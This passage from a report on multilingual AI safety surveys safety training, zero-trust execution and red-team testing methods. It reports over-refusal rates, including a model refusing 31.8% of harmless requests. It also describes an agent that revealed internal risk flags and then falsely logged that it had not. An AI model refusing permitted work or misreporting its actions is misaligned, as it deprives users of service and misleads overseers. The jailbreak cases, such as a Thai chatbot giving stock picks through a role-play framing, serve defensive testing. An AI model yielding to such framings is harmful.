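CaMeL's separation should still hold in Khmer, because the interpreter tracks where a value came from, not what language it is in. It is less certain how many tasks the system would complete, because the planning model may misunderstand the request and the quarantined model may extract the wrong name or date from a Khmer document. On AssetOpsBench, stronger models lost fewer tasks when run with CaMeL, so the loss may be larger in languages that a model knows less well. CaMeLoT can use a language model to turn the user's request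 into formal rules, so it could also enforce the wrong rule if that model misreads the request.

### Writing policies and asking for confirmation

Someone has to write a rule for each tool and update it when the tool or the business changes. The vending machine needs only a few lines, but an office assistant may have dozens of tools that it can combine in many ways. The work of writing these policies has also limited research. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its tests on *AgentDyn* because CaMeL needed extensive policies for each group of tasks. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left it out of another benchmark, partly for the same reason. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without policies because any choice of policies would have been arbitrary and affected the results.

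Rules also block reasonable exceptions. If the shop allows refunds for 30 days, the software will reject a late request from a customer who was in hospital on day 30. The application needs a way to send such cases to staff who can read the customer's language, or customers who write in Khmer will get worse service than those who write in English.

When rules cannot determine whether an action should be allowed, the software can ask the user to confirm it. People who receive many such requests tend to approve them without reading, a problem known as confirmation fatigue. Suppose an assistant asks 40 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious. The user would see a malicious request about once every 250 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. Developers should therefore reserve confirmation for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as a payment to a new account.

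The software should also write the confirmation message itself, from the actual request. A manipulated model might describe a payment to an attacker as a payment to the electricity company. A fixed template that shows the amount and the account number avoids this, and a translator has to prepare it only once for each language.

### Harmful and wrong replies

Zero-trust execution has little effect on what the model writes. After the software blocks the soda sale, the model can still tell the customer that the promotion is real. Similarly, with CaMeL, a sentence planted in a product review cannot make the assistant buy anything outside its plan, but it can still distort the summary the user reads.

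A chatbot's wrong answers can cause serious harm even when it makes no tool calls. Patil cites New York City's MyCity chatbot, which advised businesses to break housing and employment laws, and a ruling that held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's incorrect advice. Rules on tool calls would not have stopped either chatbot from giving that advice.

Developers can reduce this risk for facts that are already in a database. Software can insert the price, the refund decision or the delivery date into a fixed sentence in the customer's language, so the model does not have to write it. This does not work for open questions, such as whether two medicines are safe to take together, because the accuracy of the answer depends on how well the model handles both the subject and the language.

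## Does training for each language make a model safer?

Checks on actions do little about what a model writes, so developers also train the model itself. Safety training in several languages usually reduces harmful answers, often by more than half, and some of the improvement carries over to languages not in the training data. It can also make a model refuse more harmless requests, and some kinds of training have made models less safe. The experiments measure harmful content, so they do not show whether training in Khmer would help a chatbot withhold a password from someone who asks for it in Khmer.

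### What developers can adapt

Lemofouet and colleagues sort the methods in their August 2026 review into those that change the training data, those that change the training objective and those that edit the model's internals. A developer who has the model's weights (another name for its parameters) can make changes at four points:

- Safety training changes many or all of the main model's weights. One model then serves every language.
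- Add-on weights leave the main model as it is. The developer trains a small extra set, perhaps one for each language.
- Steering changes the model's internal activity while it is answering.
- Calibration sets how readily a safeguard acts in each language, for example the threshold at which a classifier blocks a message.

A common add-on method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A model stores most of its weights in large tables called matrices. LoRA freezes a matrix W and adds the product of two thin ones:

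new matrix = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, the developer trains only 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many. The application could load a Khmer add-on for Khmer messages and a Thai one for Thai messages, but it would have to detect the language correctly, and neither add-on would suit a message that mixed the two.

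Steering can use the refusal direction, the pattern of internal activity that separates refused requests from answered ones:

new activity = activity + strength × refusal direction

A language in which the model refuses too rarely may need a higher strength, but setting it too high makes the model refuse harmless requests as well. Soteria, a 2025 method described in Lemofouet and colleagues' review, makes a narrower change by adjusting only the attention heads (parts of the model that relate tokens to each other) that contribute most to harmful answers in a particular language. The review reports far fewer harmful answers with little loss of language quality.

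### Training on answers and on preferences

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest kind of safety training:

1. The developer collects harmful and harmless requests in each language.
2. People or another model write a good answer to each request. This is a refusal if the request is harmful and a useful answer if it is not.
3. The model predicts each answer token by token, and software adjusts the weights to make the good answer more probable.
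4. The developer tests the model on new requests.

As in the training by Guo and colleagues, the harmless requests keep the model from refusing too often.

Preference training also uses a bad answer to each request. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method, software compares the model with a frozen copy from before the training:

gap = log(new p(safe) / old p(safe)) − log(new p(unsafe) / old p(unsafe))

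loss = −log σ(β × gap)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to an answer, σ is the function that turns any number into a probability, and β is a constant the developer chooses. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. At first the two models are identical, so the gap is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the unsafe one, the gap rises to about 1.39 and, with β = 1, the loss falls to about 0.22.

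*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes preference training as the most resource-intensive approach it compared, because every request needs a pair of contrasting answers.

### The first experiments

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, by Deng and colleagues, proposed an early remedy called Self-Defense. A language model expands a few English examples into a larger set, translates the set into other languages, and then trains on the result. Deng and colleagues created 50 English pairs of requests and answers, 30% with harmful requests and 70% with general ones. Translations into nine languages brought the total to 500 pairs, which they used to fine-tune ChatGPT through OpenAI's service.

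Outside English, ChatGPT's rate of unsafe answers to plain harmful requests fell from 10.19% to 3.95%. When Deng and colleagues added a known jailbreak, the rate fell only from 80.92% to 60.00%. Increasing the share of safety examples in the training data made the model safer but lowered its scores on general reasoning tests. They suggest that the scores fell because most of the training refusals were short and explained little.

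Shen and colleagues were less optimistic in *The Language Barrier*. They translated English safety data into other languages and used it to train Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter open model from Meta. They tried supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to score answers and the main model is trained to earn higher scores. The table shows the share of relevant answers that were harmful in five high-resource and five low-resource languages.

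| Version of Llama 2 | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on translations | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| RLHF on translations | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Every method helped the high-resource languages more. Fine-tuning on a single low-resource language helped neither group. Shen and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was the small amount of text in low-resource languages in the model's original training. But their figures for those languages exclude irrelevant answers, which made up about 72% of the model's answers even after fine-tuning.

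*All Languages Matter* (2023) found some evidence that English safety training carries over to other languages, but not enough to make separate work in each language unnecessary.

### Transferring safety from a strong language

Safety data is scarce outside English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a growing gap between English and other languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. Transfer methods try to work around this shortage by using what a model has already learned in a well-covered language.

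Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measured how strongly a model prefers safe answers in each language:

reward gap = average log-probability per token of the safe answer − the same average for the unsafe answer

In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. A typical token of the safe answer was therefore about 4.9 times as probable as a typical token of the unsafe one in English, but only 1.05 times as probable in Swahili. MPO trains the model to match the English gap in other languages:

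loss = (β × gap in the other language − English gap)² + (change in internal activity for English)²

The last term discourages changes to how the model processes English. Zhao and colleagues took 100 English preference pairs and machine-translated them into six languages, for a total of 700 pairs. The table compares attack success rates on Deng and colleagues' MultiJail prompts for MPO and other training methods that used the same data.

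| Training of Llama 3.1 | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 14.6% | 20.3% | 52.4% | 16.8% | 49.5% | 37.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.7% | 9.8% | 31.4% | 8.6% | 31.8% | 39.4% |
| DPO | 6.4% | 3.2% | 15.9% | 2.5% | 22.9% | 37.1% |
| CPO, another preference method | 22.9% | 41.3% | 29.2% | 38.1% | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| MPO | 2.2% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 1.9% | 12.4% | 10.8% |

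DPO reduced the rate of successful attacks in every language except Swahili, where it hardly changed. MPO reduced the Swahili rate by more than two thirds, with little change in the model's general ability. This is strong evidence that a small amount of translated data can be enough to make a model safer. However, Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant answers as successful attacks, so some of the improvement may come from clearer refusals rather than fewer harmful answers.

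The method depends on a good source language. When Zhao and colleagues used the Bengali gap instead of the English gap as the target, the average attack success rate rose from 31.9% to 58.2%. For Qwen2.5, Chinese worked better than English. Zhang and colleagues found that some models were least safe in English, so a developer should measure the model's safety in every candidate language before choosing one.

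Other researchers have found different ways to transfer safety:

- *Self-Distillation* uses the model's own behaviour in high-resource languages as the example to follow. Only four of its ten test languages were in the training data, but safety also improved in low-resource languages that were not.
- Consistency training, which Lemofouet and colleagues describe, encourages similar internal activity when the same request arrives in different languages. It needs no example answers in the new languages.
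- *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) trains the internal pathways that several languages share. In two lower-resource languages, attack success rates fell from 49.52% and 37.78% to 10.79% and 5.71%. The starting rates match those for Bengali and Swahili in the study by Zhao and colleagues, so the new method probably did slightly better than MPO on the same test.
- *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) calculates a direct change to a small set of weights. Lemofouet and colleagues report that it made attacks less successful in low-resource languages and had little effect on reasoning.

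### The case for data from each language

Supporters of native data argue that people ask for things differently in each language. Signs of authority, polite forms and taboos also vary. Translated data misses much of this variety, whether it is used to train the main model or a classifier.

A transfer method also cannot pass on a rule the model has never learned. If the model's English training didn't cover a toxic product sold in Hausa-speaking areas, it has no refusal to transfer. Zhao and colleagues defend transfer by arguing that safety guidelines are universal, and leave differences in cultural values to future work. The two sides are therefore partly discussing different harms, since bomb instructions are dangerous everywhere but insulting a monarch is a crime only in some countries.

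Krasnodębska and colleagues compared training data from different sets of languages. They took two sizes of Llama 3.1 whose refusals had been removed and used DPO to train them to refuse again. Their data covers 12 European languages, and language models generated the requests separately in each. The table gives attack success rates on new requests. The lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

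| Training data | Pairs | 8B, all 12 languages | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, all 12 languages | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4% | 59.0% | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.5% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

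(8B and 70B are the sizes of the models, in billions of parameters.)

Training in all 12 languages gave the best results for the larger of the two models tested by Krasnodębska and colleagues. In Slovenian, that model's attack success rate was 19.8% after English-only training and 1.5% after training in all 12 languages. The smaller model did better with English alone than with all 12, although the researchers write that using all 12 was best for both models.

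In further tests, the researchers trained the smaller model on one language at a time. For 7 of the 11 other languages, training in English protected the model better than training in the language itself. In Latvian, for example, attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training.

The results for both multilingual and English-only training have limits. The set with all 12 languages is twelve times as large as the English one, so the larger model may have benefited from more data rather than more languages. English-only training also made the smaller model answer in the wrong language more often. For questions in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, the share answered in the same language fell by nearly 40%. The models had also learned to refuse before that ability was removed, and restoring it may be easier than teaching it for the first time. Even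 Latvian has far more text available than many of the world's languages.

*How I Aligned Your Model* compared general and local versions of the same harmful requests. It replaced the harmful words in English requests with labelled blanks, translated the resulting templates, and filled the blanks with either general terms or local ones, such as the name of an extremist group in the country. With the same surrounding wording, both versions broke the models' safeguards about equally often, but only 40% to 45% of the requests that succeeded with at least one version succeeded with both.

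A developer who tests only translations will therefore miss some failures. But among the failures that appeared with only one version of a request, about 45% came from the version with local terms and 55% from the one with general terms. Some of the benefit may come from more variety in the requests, whether or not it is local.

Native data also takes a long time to produce. If a native speaker needed ten minutes to write and check each preference pair, 2,889 pairs would take about 480 hours for one language and 5,800 hours for 12. Careful selection could reduce this time. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a Hindi study in which 40,000 filtered translations worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. They also describe a study of Singlish, Singapore's informal English, that cut toxic output by 99%. Part of its method uses single answers labelled good or bad, which are easier to collect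 than pairs.

None of these experiments compares native-written and translated data by training the same model on equal amounts of each, which would test the dispute most directly. The evidence so far favours starting with transfer for widely recognised harms, in languages the model already understands fairly well. Native speakers can then add examples of local harms and phrasings that the translations lack. SEA-Guard shows that training on local content can help a classifier recognise such harms, but a chatbot's main model also has to answer well.

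### Refusals of harmless requests

The templates in *How I Aligned Your Model* can also produce harmless requests if a developer fills the same blanks with innocent terms, which gives matched pairs like those in HaloGuard's training data. The researchers used harmful and harmless versions for supervised fine-tuning and then for DPO. The table shows results for four models before training, after fine-tuning and after DPO. The first two columns of results cover up to 60 languages.

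| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests | Score on school maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 50.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 3.0% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 13.5% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.8% → 72.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 75.6% → 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 67.9% → 68.5% |

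All four models became safer on this test, and safety improved almost as much in languages outside the training data as in those it included. Fine-tuning alone increased refusals of harmless requests in three models. DPO then reduced them, but Olmo still refused about seven times as many harmless requests as it had before fine-tuning. All four models also became worse at maths, which the researchers attribute partly to the general training data they mixed in.

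The safety gains were less consistent on tests from other sources. On a separate collection of toxic prompts, two of the four models did slightly worse after training. The over-refusal figures may be too high, because human raters agreed with the "harmless" label on requests only 65% of the time.

Safety training may also lead a model to leave useful details out of its answers to harmless questions, which a refusal rate doesn't measure. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four large models with copies that had their refusal direction removed. The models answered harmless questions that sound sensitive, in six languages, and another model picked the more helpful answer. In three of the four, including Gemma 3, safety training generally reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English. Many of those languages also gained less protection. On two of the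 three sets of questions, most of the loss in helpfulness came from less informative answers rather than refusals.

Qwen3 was the exception, with the greatest loss in English. Yoon and colleagues then trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model that differed only in whether 20,000 of their training examples were English safety data. The version without safety data gave the better answer in 57.9% of English comparisons and in an average of 41.6% in four other languages. English safety data therefore does not always reduce answer quality more in other languages than in English, so developers have to measure the loss for each model and language.

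### When fine-tuning weakens safety

A 2025 study by Upadhayay and Behzadan, cited by Ifebi and colleagues, found that fine-tuning a model on harmless text in a low-resource language was enough to make it comply with harmful requests. Lemofouet and colleagues suggest that learning a new language can interfere with safety rules the model learned earlier. Ifebi and colleagues also cite Poppi and colleagues, who found that safety damage in one language spreads to others through only about a fifth of the model's weights.

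A shop that fine-tunes a model on thousands of polite Khmer replies about orders might improve its customer service but make the model's refusals less reliable in Khmer, Thai and English. The shop would not notice the problem by reading its training data, because every example is harmless.

Even safety training can make a model less safe. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, CPO reduced the attack success rate in Korean from 52.4% to 29.2% but raised it in Swahili from 37.8% to 67.0%. A developer who tested only in Korean would have thought the model was safer. Lemofouet and colleagues describe researchers who trained open models to copy a stronger model's refusals. Jailbreak success rose by up to 16.6 percentage points because some of the copied refusals were ambiguous. Filtering these out made the increase smaller.

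After each change, the developer should retest every supported language, including those the new data does not cover, with the same harmful and harmless requests as before. The developer should also keep the old version in case results get worse in any language. A new add-on, a different steering strength or an update from the model's provider also counts as a change.

Developers may also be able to repair a weakened model without more training. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, took models fine-tuned for low-resource languages and replaced or blended some of their layers with layers from an English safety model. The combined models gave fewer harmful answers and did about as well on general tests. The method works only if the models have matching layers and the developer can edit their weights.

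### Options when the model is closed

Businesses that rent a closed model cannot use steering, layer swapping or weight editing, but they have other options.

| Option | Cost | Coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's fine-tuning service | Example answers, training fees and retesting | The languages in the data, and perhaps others | May weaken safety in some languages |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | Very low | Any language the model understands | The model may not follow them |
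| Translation into English and back | A translator and some delay | Languages the translator handles well | May lose the meaning or the harmful intent |
| A separate classifier | Labelled messages and a threshold for each language | The harms in its training data | False alarms and missed attacks |
| A different model | Tests of several candidates | The languages its maker trained it for | Other behaviour changes too |

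Self-Defense shows that a business can fine-tune a closed model with a few hundred examples, if the provider allows it. The business does not control the rest of the training, so it still has to retest every language.

Translation can improve ordinary answers as well as safety checks. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that the smaller Llama model gave more fluent and correct answers in lower-resource languages when another model translated the request into English and the answer back, but the larger model improved little.

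Switching to a different model may help more than any of these. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of translated harmful requests and refused 3.5% of harmless ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 gave unsafe answers to 5.3% of the harmful requests and refused 7.7% of the harmless ones. But the ranking can depend on the test. On a second set of requests, Qwen3.5 refused 17.0% of the harmless ones and Llama 3.3 refused 12.8%.

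A model that rarely gives harmful answers can also serve users poorly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of the translated harmful requests, but it refused 31.8% of the harmless ones. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that its refusals were almost always the same short English sentence, whatever language the user had written in. A Latvian customer who reads no English would not learn why the chatbot had refused or what to ask instead.

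## How should the defences be tested in each language?

Developers have to check that their defences work in every language the application supports. They need to run each test repeatedly, write prompts in the forms of each language that customers use, include harmless messages as well as attacks, and score the results reliably.

### What one refusal proves

A model's replies vary from run to run, so an attack that fails once may succeed the next time. This is why IMDA recommends repeated runs. If a prompt leaks data in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing at least one leak in n independent runs is:

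chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A prompt that leaks 2% of the time has a 98% chance of looking safe in a single run. Even if a tester runs it fifty times, there is about a 36% chance that no run will leak.

By the same formula, if the true rate were 1%, 300 runs would all be clean only about 5% of the time. After 300 clean runs, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%.

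| Runs without a leak | Highest leak rate that fits the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits apply only to the prompt that the tester ran. A tester who runs one Khmer prompt 300 times learns little about a differently worded one, so a test also needs many different prompts. If a tester tries 50 prompts and finds no leak, up to 5.8% of similar prompts could still leak, even if the tester ran each of the 50 often enough to be sure that it doesn't.

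Comparing two languages takes even more runs. If the true leak rates were 2% in English and 4% in Khmer, a tester would need about 1,100 independent attempts in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### A test procedure

A developer can follow the same steps for each language:

1. Define failure before the test starts, for example as a reply that contains any part of another customer's address. The scoring rule matters, since most models in Migone's 79-language study changed rank when the rule changed.
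2. Prepare matched prompts, with the same attacks in every language, and have native speakers correct the translations. Without matching, as *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* points out, a gap between languages may come from how the test was built.
3. Ask native speakers to write further attacks from scratch.
4. Include formal and informal speech, regional varieties, romanised text and mixed languages, if customers use them.
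5. Add harmless messages in each of these styles, to measure how often the application blocks or misunderstands ordinary customers.
6. Run each attack several times in a new session, and report the results for each language and style separately.
7. Repeat the test after every change, including a new threshold or a revised system prompt.

The matched prompts make results comparable across languages, while the native speakers' prompts are more likely to reveal weaknesses that exist in only one language. Developers should report results for the two sets separately, because the native speakers' prompts may be harder in one language than in another.

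Ready-made benchmarks cover only part of this procedure. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of which test safety. Among the safety benchmarks, 18 did not account for dialects or mixed languages, and only five systematically measured how often a system rejects harmless text. These counts are approximate because the two reviewers gave identical ratings only 51% of the time on a sample of 12 benchmarks, though they later resolved their differences and refined their definitions.

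Several of the benchmarks show that testers can miss problems if they don't check translations or if they test only formal language. In LinguaSafe, 71% of the first Bengali translations and 36% of the Malay ones had errors. A more careful process with human correction cut these rates to 12% and 3%. In IndoSafety, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in local languages such as Javanese.

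Testing the defences on harmless messages matters as much as testing them on attacks. CSRT, another benchmark in the review, tested filters that treat statistically unusual text as a likely attack. The filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries and 97.9% of harmless mixed-language ones.

An average score across languages can hide a failure in one of them. In RabakBench, a test built for Singapore, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 of 78.9% in Singlish and 2.3% in Tamil, which average to about 41%.

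A small test using native speakers is affordable. One benchmark in the review paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt prompts to their languages. If each prompt took ten minutes, 100 prompts would cost about $320 to $900 per language.

### The Thai bank's chatbot

Jingjai, the Thai staff-benefits chatbot that strayed into investment advice, belongs to KASIKORN Business Technology Group (KBTG), the technology arm of a large Thai bank. It is meant to answer employees' questions about insurance and other benefits with facts, not recommendations. *Jingjai*, a case study from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, describes how the security company Vulcan tested the chatbot in Thai, English, mixed Thai and English, and romanised Thai.

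Vulcan combined 11 threats with 29 attack techniques, which gave 319 test cases in each form of language and 1,276 in total. It repeated identical attacks in separate sessions to find intermittent failures. Native Thai speakers wrote the romanised prompts. The work took a team of fewer than three people about two weeks at Vulcan, and two people about four weeks at KBTG.

In one test, the chatbot received a request in Thai, presented as a playful writing task, for shares to buy on the Thai stock exchange. It named specific securities, which an employee could have read as investment guidance. The case study suggests that the restrictions may be weaker in Thai, but it does not report how the chatbot answered the same request in English.

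Overall, attacks succeeded slightly more often in Thai than in English, but the case study gives no rates. With 319 cases in each form, even a gap between 10% and 13% could easily be due to chance.

Attacks in romanised Thai succeeded less often, but only because the chatbot did not fully understand the text. Even so, when a tester asked in romanised Thai how it prepared its answers, the chatbot began to describe its search settings and internal tools.

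Testing the chatbot with harmless questions can reveal this false impression of safety. If it correctly answers 95% of ordinary questions in Thai but only 40% in romanised Thai, a low attack success rate in romanised Thai is weak evidence of good safeguards. The attack success rate could also rise when the developer switches to a model that understands romanised Thai better.

Vulcan also tested three local risks. The chatbot did well on questions about the border dispute with Cambodia and insults to the monarchy, but it showed bias against people from rural Thailand compared with people from Bangkok.

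### Completed tasks and mishandled data

Data can leak without any attack. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes. Agents carried out 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees and handling refunds, while another language model played the user. Each institute built its own test system and ran every task ten times on each of three unnamed models.

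The institutes scored correctness and safety separately. An agent was fully correct if it met every requirement of the task, and fully safe if it handled all sensitive data properly. In one task, a pushy customer asked about a late laptop and demanded the supplier's name and prices, which the agent was not allowed to reveal. The table shows the results in Singapore's system.

| Model | Correctness criteria met | Safety criteria met | Runs both fully correct and fully safe |
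|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 43.3% | 0% |
| B | 96.7% | 100% | 80% |
| C | 100% | 46.7% | 0% |

A test that checked only whether the customer got a delivery update would have ranked model B last. No model was both fully correct and fully safe in more than 58.3% of its runs across either institute's six tasks.

Agents' accounts of their work were unreliable. In a refund task, one agent noted that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags, listed them in its message to the customer, and then recorded that it had not revealed them. Testers therefore need to check the actual messages and tool calls.

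An agent can also seem safe because it never reaches the risky step. If it fails to send an email, it cannot leak a password in that email. Baek and colleagues marked the safety criteria in such cases "not applicable" and left them out of the safety score. In an earlier round, described in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), 82% of the weakest model's safety criteria in the Korean system were marked "not applicable", so its safety score of 59.6% rested on only 47 checks.

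Neither round compared languages, but the same problem is likely when an agent understands a language poorly. For each language, testers should report both the safety score and the share of safety criteria that went untested.

Results also depend on the test system. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, model B was fully correct and fully safe in 58.3% of runs in Singapore's system and 35.0% in Korea's. A developer who compares Khmer with English, or a new version with an old one, should therefore keep the rest of the set-up the same.

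### When to trust an AI judge

A full test can produce thousands of replies, so testers often use another language model to score them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes one check of such judges. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government-backed institutes, tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. A third model judged the replies, and people then checked its verdicts.

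The judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. They disagreed on at most 5% in Cantonese, English, Malay and Swahili, so the amount of text available in a language does not predict how well a judge will do. The ranking is rough because each language had few annotators and some languages had only part of the test.

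The labels covered whether a reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. In French, the judge and the annotators agreed on acceptability in 97% of cases, so most of their disagreement there was probably about refusals.

The judge's most common mistake was to accept a reply that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. In a French test, a model refused to reveal a password but added that it was not "Delta012", which was in fact the password. The judge recorded no leak, though an exact-match search would have found the password.

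In Farsi, refusals often come after an explanation, because a blunt "no" can seem impolite. The judge missed refusals that did not come at the start. It also gave different verdicts on a Farsi story about a gunslinger with an Afghan name and an English version whose hero had a Western name.

Judges do better on narrow factual questions. In the final round of the Korean and Singaporean test, they answered questions such as whether any email contained an API key. They agreed with people on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. In the earlier round, they agreed with people on 82% of safety scores.

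The narrow questions may not explain this improvement, because the earlier round also used them. The two figures also may not be comparable, because the Singapore AI Safety Institute does not state whether the 18% refers to single criteria or whole runs. In the final round, the judge agreed with people on every criterion in only 91.7% of Singapore's runs.

LLM judges are weaker when a verdict depends on professional rules. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found them unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better on obvious harm such as violence. The judges' consistency also varied with the language and style of the text. A judge asked whether Jingjai's reply was "safe" might therefore have missed the problem. It would be better to ask whether the reply recommended a specific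 share.

A judge that makes different mistakes in two languages can create a false gap between their measured leak rates, as in the example from Chouldechova and colleagues. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies leak data in each of English and Khmer, and the judge catches 18 of them in each language. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the clean replies in English and 5% in Khmer, the measured leak rates will be about 2.8% and 6.7%.

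Testers can check a judge in several ways:

- Give it the same reply in two languages. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that a reliable judge should reach consistent verdicts on parallel texts.
- Use a second judge, as the network did in a later exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). But *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) warns that judges may share systematic errors, so their agreement does not prove that they are right.
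- Have people who know the language read every flagged reply and a random sample of the others. If they find no missed leak among 300 replies that the judge passed, the share of missed leaks among such replies is probably below 1%.

People also disagree, especially about borderline cases. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared a GPT-4o judge with 18 bilingual annotators on 3,000 replies. Agreement was 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Partial credit for near misses raised this only to 0.67, so borderline cases seem to explain little of the disagreement.

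If a tester plants a random code as the secret, as IMDA did, an exact-match search can find verbatim leaks. A judge or a person then only has to look for translated, encoded or partial versions.

### Testing the whole application

A developer who tests the intent classifier, the main model and the output filter separately and multiplies the results can badly underestimate the risk. The table shows an invented application in English and in a weaker language.

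| | Attacks missed in English | Attacks missed in the weaker language |
|---|---|---|
| Intent classifier | 10% | 40% |
| Main model | 20% | 60% |
| Output filter | 20% | 50% |
| All three, if their failures are independent | 0.4% | 12% |
| All three, if their failures overlap as much as possible | 10% | 40% |

If the layers fail independently, then of 100 attacks in the weaker language, the classifier would let 40 through, the model would leak data in 24 of those, and the filter would miss 12 of the leaks. Each layer's failure rate is only 2.5 to 4 times its rate in English, but together the layers let through 30 times as many attacks.

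The layers may fail on the same attacks, as two similar classifiers often do. If the model and the filter both fail on all 40 attacks that the classifier misses, all 40 succeed. Measuring each layer separately does not show how much the failures overlap. In IMDA's exercise, testers got past all three layers of GPT101.

Developers therefore need to send attacks through the complete application, with the same system prompt, tools and conversation history that customers will encounter. The network's joint exercise, for example, put the operator's instructions and the user's text into a single message, so its jailbreak results may not apply to a chatbot that keeps them separate. The application should also log what each layer did with each attack, so developers can see which layer to improve.

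Developers can test zero-trust execution more directly. They can send forbidden requests, such as a refund for another customer's order, to the software that checks tool calls, as if an attacker had taken full control of the model. The software should refuse every one. These tests do not need translating, because the rules do not depend on the language of the conversation.

Secret isolation works in every language, but only if the model never receives the secret. To check this, a developer can replace the real secret on the server with a recognisable code, run the application in normal use and under attack, and then search everything the model received, including prompts, tool results and error messages. If the code appears anywhere, the isolation has failed, even if no reply has leaked it yet.
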